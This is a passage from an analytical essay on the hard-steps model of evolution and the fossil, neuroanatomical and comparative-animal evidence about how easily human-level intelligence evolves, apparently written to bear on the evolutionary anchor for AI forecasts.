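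Shulman and Bostrom take the dates to suggest fewer than eight hard steps, but the dates do not rule out somewhat more. With n hard steps, the probability of finishing at almost exactly 4.4 billion years is proportional to n × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest for four or five steps. It is slightly higher for ten steps than for one. For thirty steps it is about 44 times lower than the maximum, and for a hundred it is negligible.

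Before looking at the dates, someone might reasonably have suspected that human brains required hundreds of separate lucky innovations. The dates make this very unlikely, which shifts some probability to the view that intelligence is easy to evolve. But Carter's argument also counts against very easy evolution, because humans should have appeared much earlier if evolving intelligence were that easy. The overall gain for the easy view depends on whether something other than luck can explain the delay.

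### How much time is left

The estimate of n depends heavily on the time remaining. Watson shows that the last of n hard steps falls, on average, at nT/(n + 1), so the best-fitting n is roughly the time used divided by the time left. With 4.4 billion years used and 1.1 billion left, n is four. Carter originally thought several billion years were left and estimated one or two steps (Shulman and Bostrom give his limit as three). After later studies reduced the estimate of the time left, he raised his count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

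Estimates of the window may now be lengthening again. As the Sun brightens, the weathering of rock removes carbon dioxide from the air, and most earlier studies estimated that land plants would starve in about a billion years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) models the case where weathering depends less on temperature than those studies assumed, as recent data suggest. The fall in carbon dioxide then slows and temporarily reverses, and plants survive for up to 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them. With 1.86 billion years left, the best fit drops from four steps to between two and three, and the figure for seven steps falls from 21% to about 8%. But if an unforeseen climate change would have ended the window in 100 million years, the best fit would be 44 steps. Carter recognized this possibility, though he called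 it ad hoc.

Watson argues that slow changes to the planet used up part of the time. On his account, about half a billion years passed between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation, when oxygen first built up in the atmosphere. At least another billion passed between the first complex cells and the changes that made way for large animals. If the next hard step could not happen during these delays, the average date of the last step becomes

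(nT + Δ) ÷ (n + 1)

where Δ is the total delay. With Δ at 1.5 billion years and humans arriving 80% of the way through a window of 5.7 billion years, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. Watson's own candidates are photosynthesis, complex cells and humans.

Carter was surprised that there were so few hard steps. He had expected tens of them, because the fossil record seemed to show a major advance, such as the placenta, every hundred million years or so. He came to think that most of these advances were improbable but unnecessary, and that many other routes would also have led to a civilization, perhaps one of egg-laying animals. If so, there were many viable paths, but nearly all of them had to pass through the same one or two points.

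By the same formula, when success is rare, a planet with twice as long a window is 2ⁿ times as likely to produce intelligence, or 128 times for seven hard steps. Stars somewhat smaller than the Sun are more common and can keep planets habitable for billions of years longer. Under SSA, a typical observer should therefore expect to live near one of these longer-lived stars. Humans do not, which is evidence for few hard steps, unless small stars are bad for life in other ways. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) do assume a higher rate of extinction on planets of smaller stars in their model of alien contact.

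### Hard steps since the first neurons

The human line separated from that of chimpanzees six million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since then, and the table supports this. Even with a total of seven hard steps, there is only a 0.8% chance that the last two both fall in this period. A long series of lucky breaks in the line of upright apes is therefore very unlikely, but a single one is not. The speed of the evolution that followed isn't evidence against a single lucky break, because only easy steps remain after the last hard one.

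The dates are much less informative about the roughly 600 million years since the first neurons. If there were seven hard steps, there is a 59% chance that at least one other fell in this period along with the last, a 19% chance that at least two others did, and a 4% chance that at least three did. Even if there were only three hard steps in Earth's history, there is a 25% chance that two of them came after the first neurons.

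Watson counts the origin of humans as an unlikely step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. But a wait that long doesn't show that the step was hard in the technical sense. If the step became possible 500 million years ago and has an expected wait of 500 million years, it would happen in time on 96% of such planets, since 1.1 billion years are still to come. Under SSA, the date when humans appeared is only about 1.2 times as probable in this case as it would be if the step were extremely hard and Earth were lucky, so the date barely helps to tell the two cases apart.

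The dates seem to provide more evidence if we start the clock later, for example at the last common ancestor of humans and dolphins, which lived about 100 million years ago. The window ends 1.2 billion years after that ancestor. If human-level intelligence were a hard step from there, the chance of reaching it in the first 100 million years would be only 8%. If the expected wait were 100 million years, the chance would be 63%. Our early arrival therefore seems to favour easy intelligence by a factor of about eight.

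The strength of this evidence depends on which ancestor we count from. If the step was hard, the chance of it happening so quickly is 0.5% counting from the ancestor shared with chimpanzees, which looks like far stronger evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The chance is 35% counting from the first neurons, which is hardly evidence at all. Any species, however lucky its origin, has ancestors of every age, so it is always possible to pick a recent one. The count has to start at an event whose date doesn't depend on when humans appeared, such as the origin of the first animal with all the prerequisites for the final step, and nobody knows which animal that was. Dolphins are more useful as a second case of a large brain evolving from small-brained ancestors.

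### Luck that the dates do not record

In the post *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, Hanson distinguishes "try-try" steps, where a population keeps searching until it succeeds, from "try-once" steps, where a system settles permanently into one of several states, only some of which allow further progress. The formula covers only try-try steps.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only a few designs can scale up to human-level intelligence. Whichever design comes first fills the available niches and shuts out later ones. If one design in a million can scale up, only one planet in a million gets such a design, but on that planet every later step can come at the usual pace. In a slide presentation, Shulman listed this as one of three ways to interpret the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. The nervous system of their common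 ancestor with humans might have been unusually easy to extend, and observers would exist only on planets where such a nervous system had evolved.

An early dead end of this kind would raise the luck factor in the formula for the evolutionary anchor to a million, even though no step was slow. A programmer trying to repeat evolution in a computer would be better placed than nature, because a simulation doesn't have to keep the first nervous system that works. But finding out which designs can scale would take a lot of computation if the difference shows up only after a long run.

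Catastrophes are another complication, because extinction can undo a step. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, generalized Carter's model to allow for this. If a catastrophe wiped out all large-brained animals once every 200 million years on average, the chance of going 600 million years without one would be 5%, compared with 61% for 100 million years. Civilizations would therefore tend to arise on planets where the remaining steps followed one another quickly. In that case hard steps could cluster near the present, and the figures for several hard steps since the first neurons would be too low. Shulman and Bostrom think that plausible rates of catastrophe would have a limited effect, because successful planets would also tend to have unusually long gaps between disasters, which would leave more time for hard steps.

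### Open windows and narrow bottlenecks

Mills and colleagues dispute that luck is needed to explain the delay. They propose that the Earth's surface was at first uninhabitable for humans and for some of their necessary forerunners, such as complex cells and animals. As conditions changed, the planet became habitable for each in turn, and each evolved relatively soon afterward, so on their view humans arrived "on time". For instance, half of the planet's history passed before there was enough oxygen for modern complex cells to thrive.

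If Mills and colleagues are right, Carter's coincidence has an ordinary explanation, because the pace of evolution depends on the planet. That would also favour evolving intelligence in a computer, since a simulation need not wait for oxygen. But they have shown only that planetary conditions could have delayed evolution. Such a delay doesn't prove that the next step was easy once conditions allowed it.

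Hanson replied in another post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated in February 2025. He grants that each major step could plausibly have waited for the right conditions. But the great changes in the history of life came at roughly similar intervals, which are also roughly similar to the 0.4 billion years life took to appear and the billion or so years that remain for life on Earth. We would expect this pattern if evolution had to pass a series of hard steps. Without them, he argues, the match with the time remaining is a remarkable coincidence.

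The similar intervals are weaker evidence than they look, because researchers partly choose which changes count as great. Watson, for example, counts an event as a candidate only if it is widely spaced from the others, so the wide spacing of his candidates can't also confirm the model. The time remaining is a better test because nobody selected it, but it is a single number, and Graham and colleagues show how uncertain it still is.

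Hanson also estimates that civilizations visible from far away arise only about once per million galaxies, so something must prevent nearly all planets from producing one. If there are no hard steps behind us, he says, the barrier must be an extremely large try-once step, most of it still ahead. Mills and colleagues accept that, if their model is right, signs of alien technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Radio silence alone wouldn't refute the model. In simulations by Spahn and Teufl, which generally assume that a civilization can detect others only within a limited distance, the median chance that we would have received a signal by now is below 6% if planets typically follow the Earth's timetable. However, their simulations leave out civilizations that spread from star to star, and Hanson is trying to explain the absence of that kind of civilization.

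Telescopes may eventually help to decide between the models. Watson expects oxygen-rich atmospheres to be rare because he regards oxygen-producing photosynthesis as a hard step, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on older planets with life. Finding many oxygen-rich planets would undermine Watson's model of early evolution. But photosynthesis is billions of years older than neurons, so the finding would not show whether any of those planets had a viable path from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence.

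Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, place a major obstacle on exactly that stretch. They argue that two transitions were harder than all the others, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. Each required a code and something to interpret it, and neither is of use without the other. In cells, the genetic code specifies the molecular machinery that reads it. The authors write this as a pair of conditions:

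I = f(C) and C = g(I)

The code C determines the interpreter I, and I helps build the organism that preserves and reproduces C. Evolution has to find a code and interpreter that meet both conditions at once and remain stable despite noise and the resources they require. One conjecture is that such a pair can lie at a saddle, a state that populations move toward from some directions but move away from if they stray to either side. Only a narrow set of paths would then lead through it.

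In the previous section's terms, this claim is that many gains which are useless separately must come together. That would explain how apes could improve steadily for millions of years and still seldom produce a language. But it is still a conjecture about the shape of the landscape, and it includes no measured waiting time. Even a real bottleneck need not be a hard step, because populations can find a narrow path quickly if they make enough attempts.

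The dates fit language as a hard step reasonably well, since the model allows one in the recent past, but they fit the genetic code less well. If these were the only two hard steps, and the code was in place within 0.4 billion years of the Earth becoming habitable, the chance of it arriving so early was about 9%. With five more hard steps in between, the chance that one of them came so early rises to 44%. Prokopenko and colleagues allow that other transitions may have been difficult without being bottlenecks in their sense.

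### From easy gains to no hard step

MTAIR's map treats easy gains in intelligence around the human level as evidence against a hard step since the first neurons. That is correct, but the evidence may be weak. On a path of a thousand small gains, 999 could be easy and one could have an expected wait of a trillion years. Someone who examined ten of the gains at random would almost certainly find all ten easy, yet evolution would fail to complete the path on nearly every planet.

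Learning that gains in intelligence are easy near the human level should change our minds more if we expected any hard step to be there. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that there was exactly one hard step between the first neurons and humans, and a 50% probability that there were none. We divide the route into ten stretches and treat the step as equally likely to be in any of them. If we then learn that the last stretch was easy, the probability of a hard step falls only to 47%. If we had thought that a hard step, if there was one, had a 50% chance of being in the last stretch, perhaps because of language, the probability would fall to 33%. With equally likely stretches, learning that nine of the ten were easy would lower it to 9%.

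The inference is stronger if the same cause makes gains easy at every stage. For example, if a brain improves whenever evolution adds more of a standard circuit, it might do so at every size, and evidence from one stage would then apply to the others. That evidence would apply least to the invention of the circuit itself, where an early dead end would also be hardest to detect.

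## Fossils, brains and other animals

The dates fit both easy and hard gains since the first neurons, but skulls and living animals provide more direct evidence. A skull shows roughly how large the brain was, so paleontologists can track brain size through several million years of hominins, the species more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees. Most of the figures below come from two reviews, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* and *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. The range for *Homo erectus* is a rounded textbook figure.

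| Hominin | Approximate age | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | 7 million years | 350 |
| *Australopithecus* | 3 million years | 450 |
| *Homo erectus* | 2 million to 100,000 years | 600–1,200 |
| *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals | the last few hundred thousand years | 1,350–1,500 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 years | 465–610 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 50,000 years | 430 |

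Brain volume is only a rough guide to intelligence. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain no larger than that of *Australopithecus*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ in living people, which would account for only 9% of the variation in IQ. Brains also did not grow in every lineage. If *Homo floresiensis* descended from *Homo erectus*, as some researchers think, its brain shrank, presumably because the disadvantages of a large brain outweighed its benefits on a small island.

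On average, the growth was slow. In living people, brain volume has a standard deviation of roughly 10% of the mean. If the same was true of earlier species and a generation lasted 25 years, a threefold increase in 3 million years was about 11 standard deviations in 120,000 generations, or less than a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation per generation. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies and estimated that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, almost exactly the median in field studies of living species. If every change had been an increase of this size, the brain would have tripled in about 73 generations, or under 2,000 years.

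Most of these changes must therefore have cancelled out. Hominins might not have been able to sustain the faster pace, but the two rates differ more than a thousandfold. This suggests that variation in brain size was plentiful, and that brains grew slowly because larger ones seldom improved fitness on balance, or improved it only slightly. Gingerich also found that the growth came in two phases, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Brain size stayed relatively stable for the other 2 million years he studied.

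Researchers disagree about whether hominin brains grew mainly within species or because larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, separated the two statistically across the hominin fossil record. They found that most of the increase occurred within species, and that it was faster in more recent lineages. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that gradual change within species would not produce the many periods without growth. If Püschel and colleagues are right, the increase came through many small gains, each of which had to benefit the individuals who carried it. Replacement would have depended more on luck, because there were at most a few dozen hominin species.

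The evidence that hominin brain evolution accelerated is fairly good. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) compared four statistical models of hominin brain size relative to body size. In the best-fitting model, relative brain size trended upward at an increasing pace. The published scores imply that the data favour this model by about 18 to 1 over a steady upward trend, but only by about 2 to 1 over accelerating change with no consistent direction.

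### Speed and selection

Rapid growth suggests that gains were easy only if selection for intelligence did not rise just as sharply. As a rough approximation,

gain per generation ≈ strength of selection for intelligence × gain per unit of selection

and only the second factor measures how easy gains are. Suppose intelligence rose ten times as fast in hominins as in earlier primates. If selection for it was no stronger than before, gains had become ten times easier. If selection was ten times stronger, gains were exactly as easy as before, and if it was a hundred times stronger, they had become ten times harder.

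Yudkowsky argues that hominin evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns. If each improvement had taken ten times as long as the last, progress would have slowed almost to a halt, but he thinks brain sizes, tools and traces of fire suggest a steady or slightly accelerating rise in intelligence. He concedes that selection for intelligence probably increased, since competition among hominins would have depended increasingly on brains. He therefore thinks returns could have been roughly constant, but not steeply falling.

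One of Yudkowsky's arguments starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Natural selection should divert energy away from any organ that gives too little benefit for the energy it uses. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy for the rest of the body. Hominin brains grew instead, so he infers that better brain designs made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call the equivalent effect in markets the Jevons paradox, as when people spend more on lighting because it has become more efficient.

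However, a brain can also grow because energy becomes easier to get. If hominins started eating more meat or cooking their food, they could have supported larger brains without any improvement in design. The growth would still show that more brain tissue was worth the energy it used, but only for animals with that diet.

Yudkowsky also uses population genetics to estimate the minimum benefit of each mutation. A mutation with reproductive advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N, and if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage would take 875 generations. One with a 0.03% advantage would take 87,500 generations, or over 2 million years, and would have only a 0.06% chance of spreading at all. If the benefits of new mutations had fallen that far, brain evolution would nearly have stopped.

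This minimum applies to reproductive success rather than intelligence. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny advantage in intelligence can greatly increase reproductive success. Each mutation could then add less to intelligence than the one before and still spread. Competition between groups or for status could have the same effect.

He also argues that if gains became much harder at higher levels, slower species should have had time to catch up. For example, chimpanzees should have evolved a simple language without full grammar while hominins were still evolving full grammar. But hominins had close rivals. Neanderthals had brains as large as modern humans' and disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory. If a leading species tends to displace its nearest competitors, we would see a wide gap between humans and other living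 species whether gains were easy or hard.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different explanation of the human lead in a 2018 blog post, which Ngo quotes and assesses in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Christiano mainly argues that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes might have greatly improved these abilities without spreading. Human intelligence is extremely useful to groups, but selection acts on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. Once such abilities began to benefit individuals, evolution could quickly select improvements that had already been possible. Ngo thought there was a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture.

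Yudkowsky and Christiano both describe late gains for which suitable mutations were available, but they disagree about how long evolution had been rewarding those gains. If Christiano is right, the chance that an environment rewards a gain (q in the earlier toy calculation) was low for the last gains, even though the designs were close together. That would support the hard paths hypothesis for natural environments, but it would be encouraging for a programmer, who can deliberately reward the missing abilities.

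MTAIR's members split this into two clues, whether selection for intelligence rose hugely in hominins compared with earlier primates and whether intelligence accelerated among hominins. The second avoids comparing hominins with other primates but has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If selection kept rising from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, as Yudkowsky himself expects, acceleration during that period doesn't show that gains were getting easier.

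### What drove the growth

Nobody has measured how strongly selection favoured intelligence in extinct hominins, so researchers have tried to work out what benefits outweighed the serious drawbacks of larger brains. These drawbacks include the energy the brain consumes, the need for longer parental care, difficult births and some mental illnesses, according to *Collective action and the collaborative brain*.

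*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models how a female should divide her energy among her brain, the rest of her body and reproduction at each age. In the model, a larger brain uses energy but helps her acquire skills, which she uses to obtain more energy. The researchers varied the proportions of four kinds of challenge she faced in obtaining it: facing nature alone, facing nature in cooperation with others, competing with other individuals, and competing as part of a group. Human-sized brains and bodies evolved when 60% of the challenges were solitary ecological ones, 30% were cooperative ecological ones and 10% were competition between groups. Cooperation tended to reduce brain size, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills.

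In a later paper, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) simulated evolution and individual development together, starting from brains and bodies about the size of those in *Australopithecus*. The simulations reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. Brain size increased in them because it was genetically correlated with the number of mature egg follicles, which selection favoured, and not because selection directly favoured larger brains.

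A standard equation in quantitative genetics shows how this can happen. Leaving out other traits,

change in brain size = V × β₁ + C × β₂

where V is the heritable variation in brain size, β₁ is direct selection on brain size, C is the genetic covariance between brain size and follicle number, and β₂ is direct selection on follicle number. If β₁ is zero, brain size still rises as long as C and β₂ are both positive. In González-Forero's model, development produces the correlation only under certain conditions, including a challenging ecology and what appears to be cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to the knowledge of the last.

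If this model is right, the tripling of the brain is poor evidence that natural selection rewarded intelligence for its own sake, and a population with the same genes and the same selection for fertility could live in a less demanding habitat and never evolve a large brain. But the simulation doesn't prove the cause by reproducing the fossil sizes, since other models might reproduce them too. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) proposes writing competing explanations as models of this kind and comparing their predictions with the fossils, because nobody can rerun human evolution as an experiment.

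Comparisons among living species have produced conflicting results. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* describes the evidence for ecological causes in humans as relatively weak, because climate and parasites are associated with skull capacity much less strongly than population density is. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, tested social, ecological and life-history explanations in primates and carnivores. In primates, brain size was consistently related to ecological factors, especially diet, though there was also some support for a social cause. In carnivores, the most prominent factor was home range size.

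If finding food or covering a large territory favors bigger brains in two such different groups of mammals, many habitats probably favor at least the earlier gains in intelligence. But no living wolf or monkey has reached human-level intelligence, so these comparisons can't show how many habitats would favor the last gains needed to reach it.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Brains of the same volume can contain different numbers of neurons because neurons vary in size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid, staining the cell nuclei and counting a sample. She and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex.

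In *The human brain in numbers* (2009), Herculano-Houzel compared how brain size increases with the number of neurons in different groups of mammals. In rodents, larger brains also have larger neurons, so a species with ten times as many neurons has a brain about 35 times as large. In primates, neurons stay nearly the same size, so ten times as many require a brain only about 11 times as large. A rodent with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human has, would need a brain of roughly 35 kilograms. A primate with that many would be expected to have a brain of about 1.2 kilograms and a body of about 66 kilograms. Both figures are close to ours, so she concluded that humans have the brain expected of a primate our size.

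This suggests that the last gains required more of an existing kind of brain rather than a new one. Yudkowsky similarly points out that human and chimpanzee brains have nearly the same parts, although intense selection on hominin brains might have built largely new organs. He attributes this to the order in which genes can spread. A gene that helps only in combination with a second gene can't spread until the second is common, and a third that depends on both must come later still. A few hundred thousand generations were enough for many separate adjustments, but not for a long chain of genes that each depend on earlier ones.

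But size was probably not the only thing that changed. Yudkowsky argues that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus* had been enough to produce a human, the change would have taken much less time, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. Gingerich's figures support this argument, since they suggest that hominins had enough variation for their brains to grow much faster. If larger brains had brought large benefits from the start, 3 million years would be surprisingly long. Perhaps additional neurons became worth the energy they used only after other changes to the brain or to how hominins lived. More neurons may in turn have made later changes more valuable.

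Elephants and whales are hard to explain by neuron counts alone. African elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, but about 98% are in the cerebellum and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. That may explain why elephants are not more intelligent than people. But one study of long-finned pilot whales, a species of dolphin, estimated 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice the human number. Whales and dolphins have a thin cortex with low neuron density and slow signals. If those features explain why they are not more intelligent than people, the brain's organization matters as well as its number of neurons, and adding neurons is an easy way to increase intelligence only in some types of brain.

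### Language and accumulated knowledge

Another view is that language or cumulative culture makes humans different in kind. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children succeeded about three quarters of the time and the apes about a third. This fits the idea that humans first gained an advantage in learning from others, and that much of the later difference in general ability comes from what they learned. But the children had already spent two years among people who taught and talked to them, and the experimenters were human, so the results don't measure inherited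 ability alone.

Small improvements in social learning can become much more valuable as copying gets better. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average length of a chain of transmission is

1 ÷ (1 − p)

Raising copying accuracy from 50% to 55% lengthens the chain from 2 links to 2.2. Raising it from 90% to 95% lengthens the chain from 10 links to 20, an example Ngo takes from Lewis and Laland. A mutation that makes copying slightly more accurate could therefore help most animals only a little but greatly help a species that already copies well.

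Ngo considered three possible reasons why chimpanzees have not evolved advanced cultural skills. He very roughly estimated a 40% chance that such skills are not very useful to a species with a chimpanzee's other abilities, a 45% chance that they are useful but selection doesn't directly favour them, and a 15% chance that they are too complex to evolve without better general and social skills. The second explanation is closest to Christiano's. A speaker gains nothing without a listener, and even a listener has to worry about lies, so the first individuals to use language might benefit little from it. But Ngo pointed out that animals have evolved other forms of cooperation, often starting among relatives, and language could have begun in the same way.

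*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models the evolution of brains together with learning. Brains in the model store useful knowledge, which individuals work out for themselves or learn from others. Under some conditions, including accurate copying and an environment rich enough to reward knowledge, more knowledge favours larger brains, which can store still more knowledge, and this in turn favours even larger brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues describe this as a narrow evolutionary pathway. On this account, the last gains in intelligence are easy once a population is on the pathway, but few environments may lead to it.

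A threshold in culture also makes human achievements weaker evidence of how hard it is to increase individual intelligence. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have landed on the Moon, but they are also far more numerous and share knowledge across continents and centuries. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical civilization of a hundred million people, raising the ability to accumulate knowledge from 0% to 1% of its maximum might matter more than raising it from 1% to 99%. Humans' lead over chimpanzees could then come largely from one change in communication, with only modest improvements in individual brains.

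He replies that culture and individual ability depend on each other. He thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if one could transfer skills directly between them. He is willing to believe that hominins crossed real thresholds, but doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the important ones.

If the human brain is just a scaled-up primate brain, the last gains in intelligence were easy to reach, and the main question is which animals could support them. If a cultural threshold made the difference, the mutations may still have been common, but they helped only animals that already had several other abilities. If symbolic language needs many parts to arise together, as Prokopenko and colleagues argue, the last gains could be hard to reach even for a primate with plenty of neurons. The first two views are compatible, since hominins may have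 crossed a cultural threshold that few lineages reach and then advanced mostly by enlarging an ordinary primate brain. The neuron counts do little to rule out the third view, because people with and without language would have nearly the same number of neurons.

### Complex learning in separate lineages

Several animals have independently evolved impressive abilities. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and leaves. In one experiment, elephants could get food only if a partner pulled the other end of a rope, and they learned to wait for the partner to arrive. The psychologist Louis Herman taught bottlenose dolphins an artificial language in which word order mattered. They could distinguish a command to take a surfboard to a person from one to take the person to the surfboard. Octopuses learn to open containers, and some carry coconut shells to use later as shelter.

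The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. Bird and mammal ancestors separated about 320 million years ago. The ancestors of elephants and dolphins separated from ours about 100 million years ago, when all these lineages had small brains. Human observers could have existed even if crows and octopuses had never become clever, so the selection effect described earlier doesn't explain these cases. They are good evidence that evolution can fairly easily produce this level of intelligence from several starting points.

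The evidence would be weaker if birds and mammals had inherited the important circuits from their common ancestor. Two 2025 papers in *Science* suggest that they did not inherit all of these circuits. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared brain development in chicks, geckos and mice. The pallium is the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian neocortex, and birds and mammals process sensory information there in similar circuits. The researchers found that the neurons in these circuits form in different places, at different times and with different patterns of gene activity in birds and mammals, and concluded that the circuits evolved separately.

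Zaremba and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, mapped cell types in the chicken pallium and compared them with those of other vertebrates. Inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of other neurons, were similar across species, while many excitatory neurons had diverged. Birds and mammals therefore inherited some of their cell types from a common ancestor. If one of those types was very hard to evolve, both groups benefited from the same lucky event, and their intelligence counts as one evolutionary success rather than two. Octopuses are better evidence on this point because their brains are structured so differently.

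Birds independently evolved a way to fit many neurons into a small space. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have more neurons than primates with brains of the same weight. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams but has over a billion neurons in its pallium, as many as some monkeys have in their cortex. So primates were not the only animals to evolve the compact neurons that made the human brain possible.

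### Why no other lineage went further

None of these animals has come close to human-level intelligence. A hard gap between their level and ours would explain this, but it could also happen if the expected wait were not very long. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* dates the enlargement of brains in parrots, corvids and whales to about 20 million years ago, and in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, to more than 400 million years ago. If elephants have also had about 20 million years, then parrots, corvids, whales and elephants have had a combined 80 million years to reach human-level intelligence, or 480 million with cephalopods. If every lineage has the same constant chance of reaching it per year, the probability that none would have succeeded is as follows.

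| Expected wait for one lineage | Probability of no success without cephalopods | Probability of no success with cephalopods |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million years | 7% | almost 0% |
| 100 million years | 45% | 0.8% |
| 300 million years | 77% | 20% |
| 1 billion years | 92% | 62% |

Without the cephalopods, the failures do little to distinguish an expected wait of 100 million years from one of a billion. Since Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, even a wait of 300 million years is too short for a hard step. Including cephalopods makes a short wait unlikely, but the date of their early brains is uncertain because soft tissue seldom fossilizes. The result also depends on how lineages are counted. Treating each of the more than one hundred corvid species as a separate attempt would make the failures look more significant, but closely related species with similar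 bodies are not independent attempts.

The table is based on the assumption that every lineage was in a position to succeed, which may not be true of octopuses. Most octopuses live alone for only a year or two, and females usually die around the time their eggs hatch. They have little time to benefit from what they learn and almost no chance to teach their young, so extra intelligence might benefit them very little even if suitable mutations were common. In that case, their 400 million years of evolution are no evidence of how rare the mutations are, but they do suggest that a viable path requires more than a habitat that rewards learning.

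The biologist E. O. Wilson emphasized such limits in *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012). He argued that a technological species needs a series of preadaptations, traits that evolved for other reasons and later made the next step possible. According to the anthropologist Cadell Last's Scientific American article *Universality of Preadaptation for the Human Condition*, Wilson listed life on land, a large body, grasping hands, and a diet of meat followed by the control of fire. Dolphins cannot make fire in the sea, and leafcutter ants, which farm fungus in elaborate nests, are too small for a large brain. Wilson noted that the ants had made no significant further advance in twenty million years.

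Wilson concluded that the combination is extremely improbable. Last accepts that body size and some means of grasping are probably important, but he doubts that anyone can show from a single case that land, meat or fire are necessary. An arm or a tentacle might grasp things as a hand does. Wilson's list also concerns technology, and some of its items may matter less for intelligence. Fire is essential for smelting metal but not obviously for abstract thought, although cooked food does provide more energy.

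The preadaptations may also be less independent than they appear in a list. Skilled hands and intelligence each make the other more useful, and long lives, large social groups and good communication probably reinforce intelligence in the same way. A complete set should therefore be less rare than the separate chances suggest, as with the correlated gains in the toy calculation. But a lineage still needs enough of them before the reinforcement can begin. Crows have long lives, social groups and good memories, but their need to fly limits how heavy their heads can be.

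A small brain can hinder improvements to the brain's design. Yudkowsky points out that if hominins had been limited to spider-sized brains, a better way of processing information would have benefited them less, because they would have had so few neurons to apply it to. A mutation with a thousandth of the benefit is about 1,000 times less likely to spread each time it arises. Small animals might therefore miss improvements that apes would easily evolve.

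Some brain designs may not scale up. A brain built like a rodent's would need an enormous skull to hold as many neurons as a human brain. About two thirds of an octopus's roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. Its nerves also lack myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals in vertebrates, so a much larger octopus brain might be slow. We could not detect this kind of early dead end from the dates. However, primates and birds both evolved brains with compact neurons, which suggests that at least this part of a scalable design is not extremely rare among land vertebrates. Nobody has shown that a bird's brain would stop improving if a flightless bird had enough energy to enlarge it.

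The remaining explanation is that humans were the first to evolve human-level intelligence. Suppose five other lineages each have an expected wait of 100 million years. The next one would succeed after 20 million years on average, and the chance of a second success within 300,000 years of the first is only about 1.5%. The first species to study the question should therefore expect to be alone, even if others could evolve such intelligence fairly soon. Humans may now prevent other species from doing so by taking over their habitats or driving them to extinction, but this cannot explain why crows and dolphins made no further progress in the millions of years before *Homo sapiens*.

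If other lineages were held back by their bodies or niches, a programmer could remove the obstacle in a simulation, for example by giving an octopus a longer life, company and hands, or by removing the weight limit on a bird. The failure of those lineages would then be weak evidence against artificial evolution, though it would still support the hard paths hypothesis for natural environments. Changing the environment would help much less if the obstacle was the brain design or the rarity of the mutations.

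Other species may have reached human-level intelligence and left no trace. A species without hands, or one that lived alone or in the sea, might never have made anything durable enough for archaeologists to find. Perhaps several species were as intelligent as humans, but only humans combined that intelligence with the other traits that seem to favour technology, such as long childhoods, social lives and unusual dexterity. If ten species had reached human-level intelligence, evolution would have needed about a tenth as much computation per success as the human case suggests, and the evolutionary anchor would fall by the same factor.

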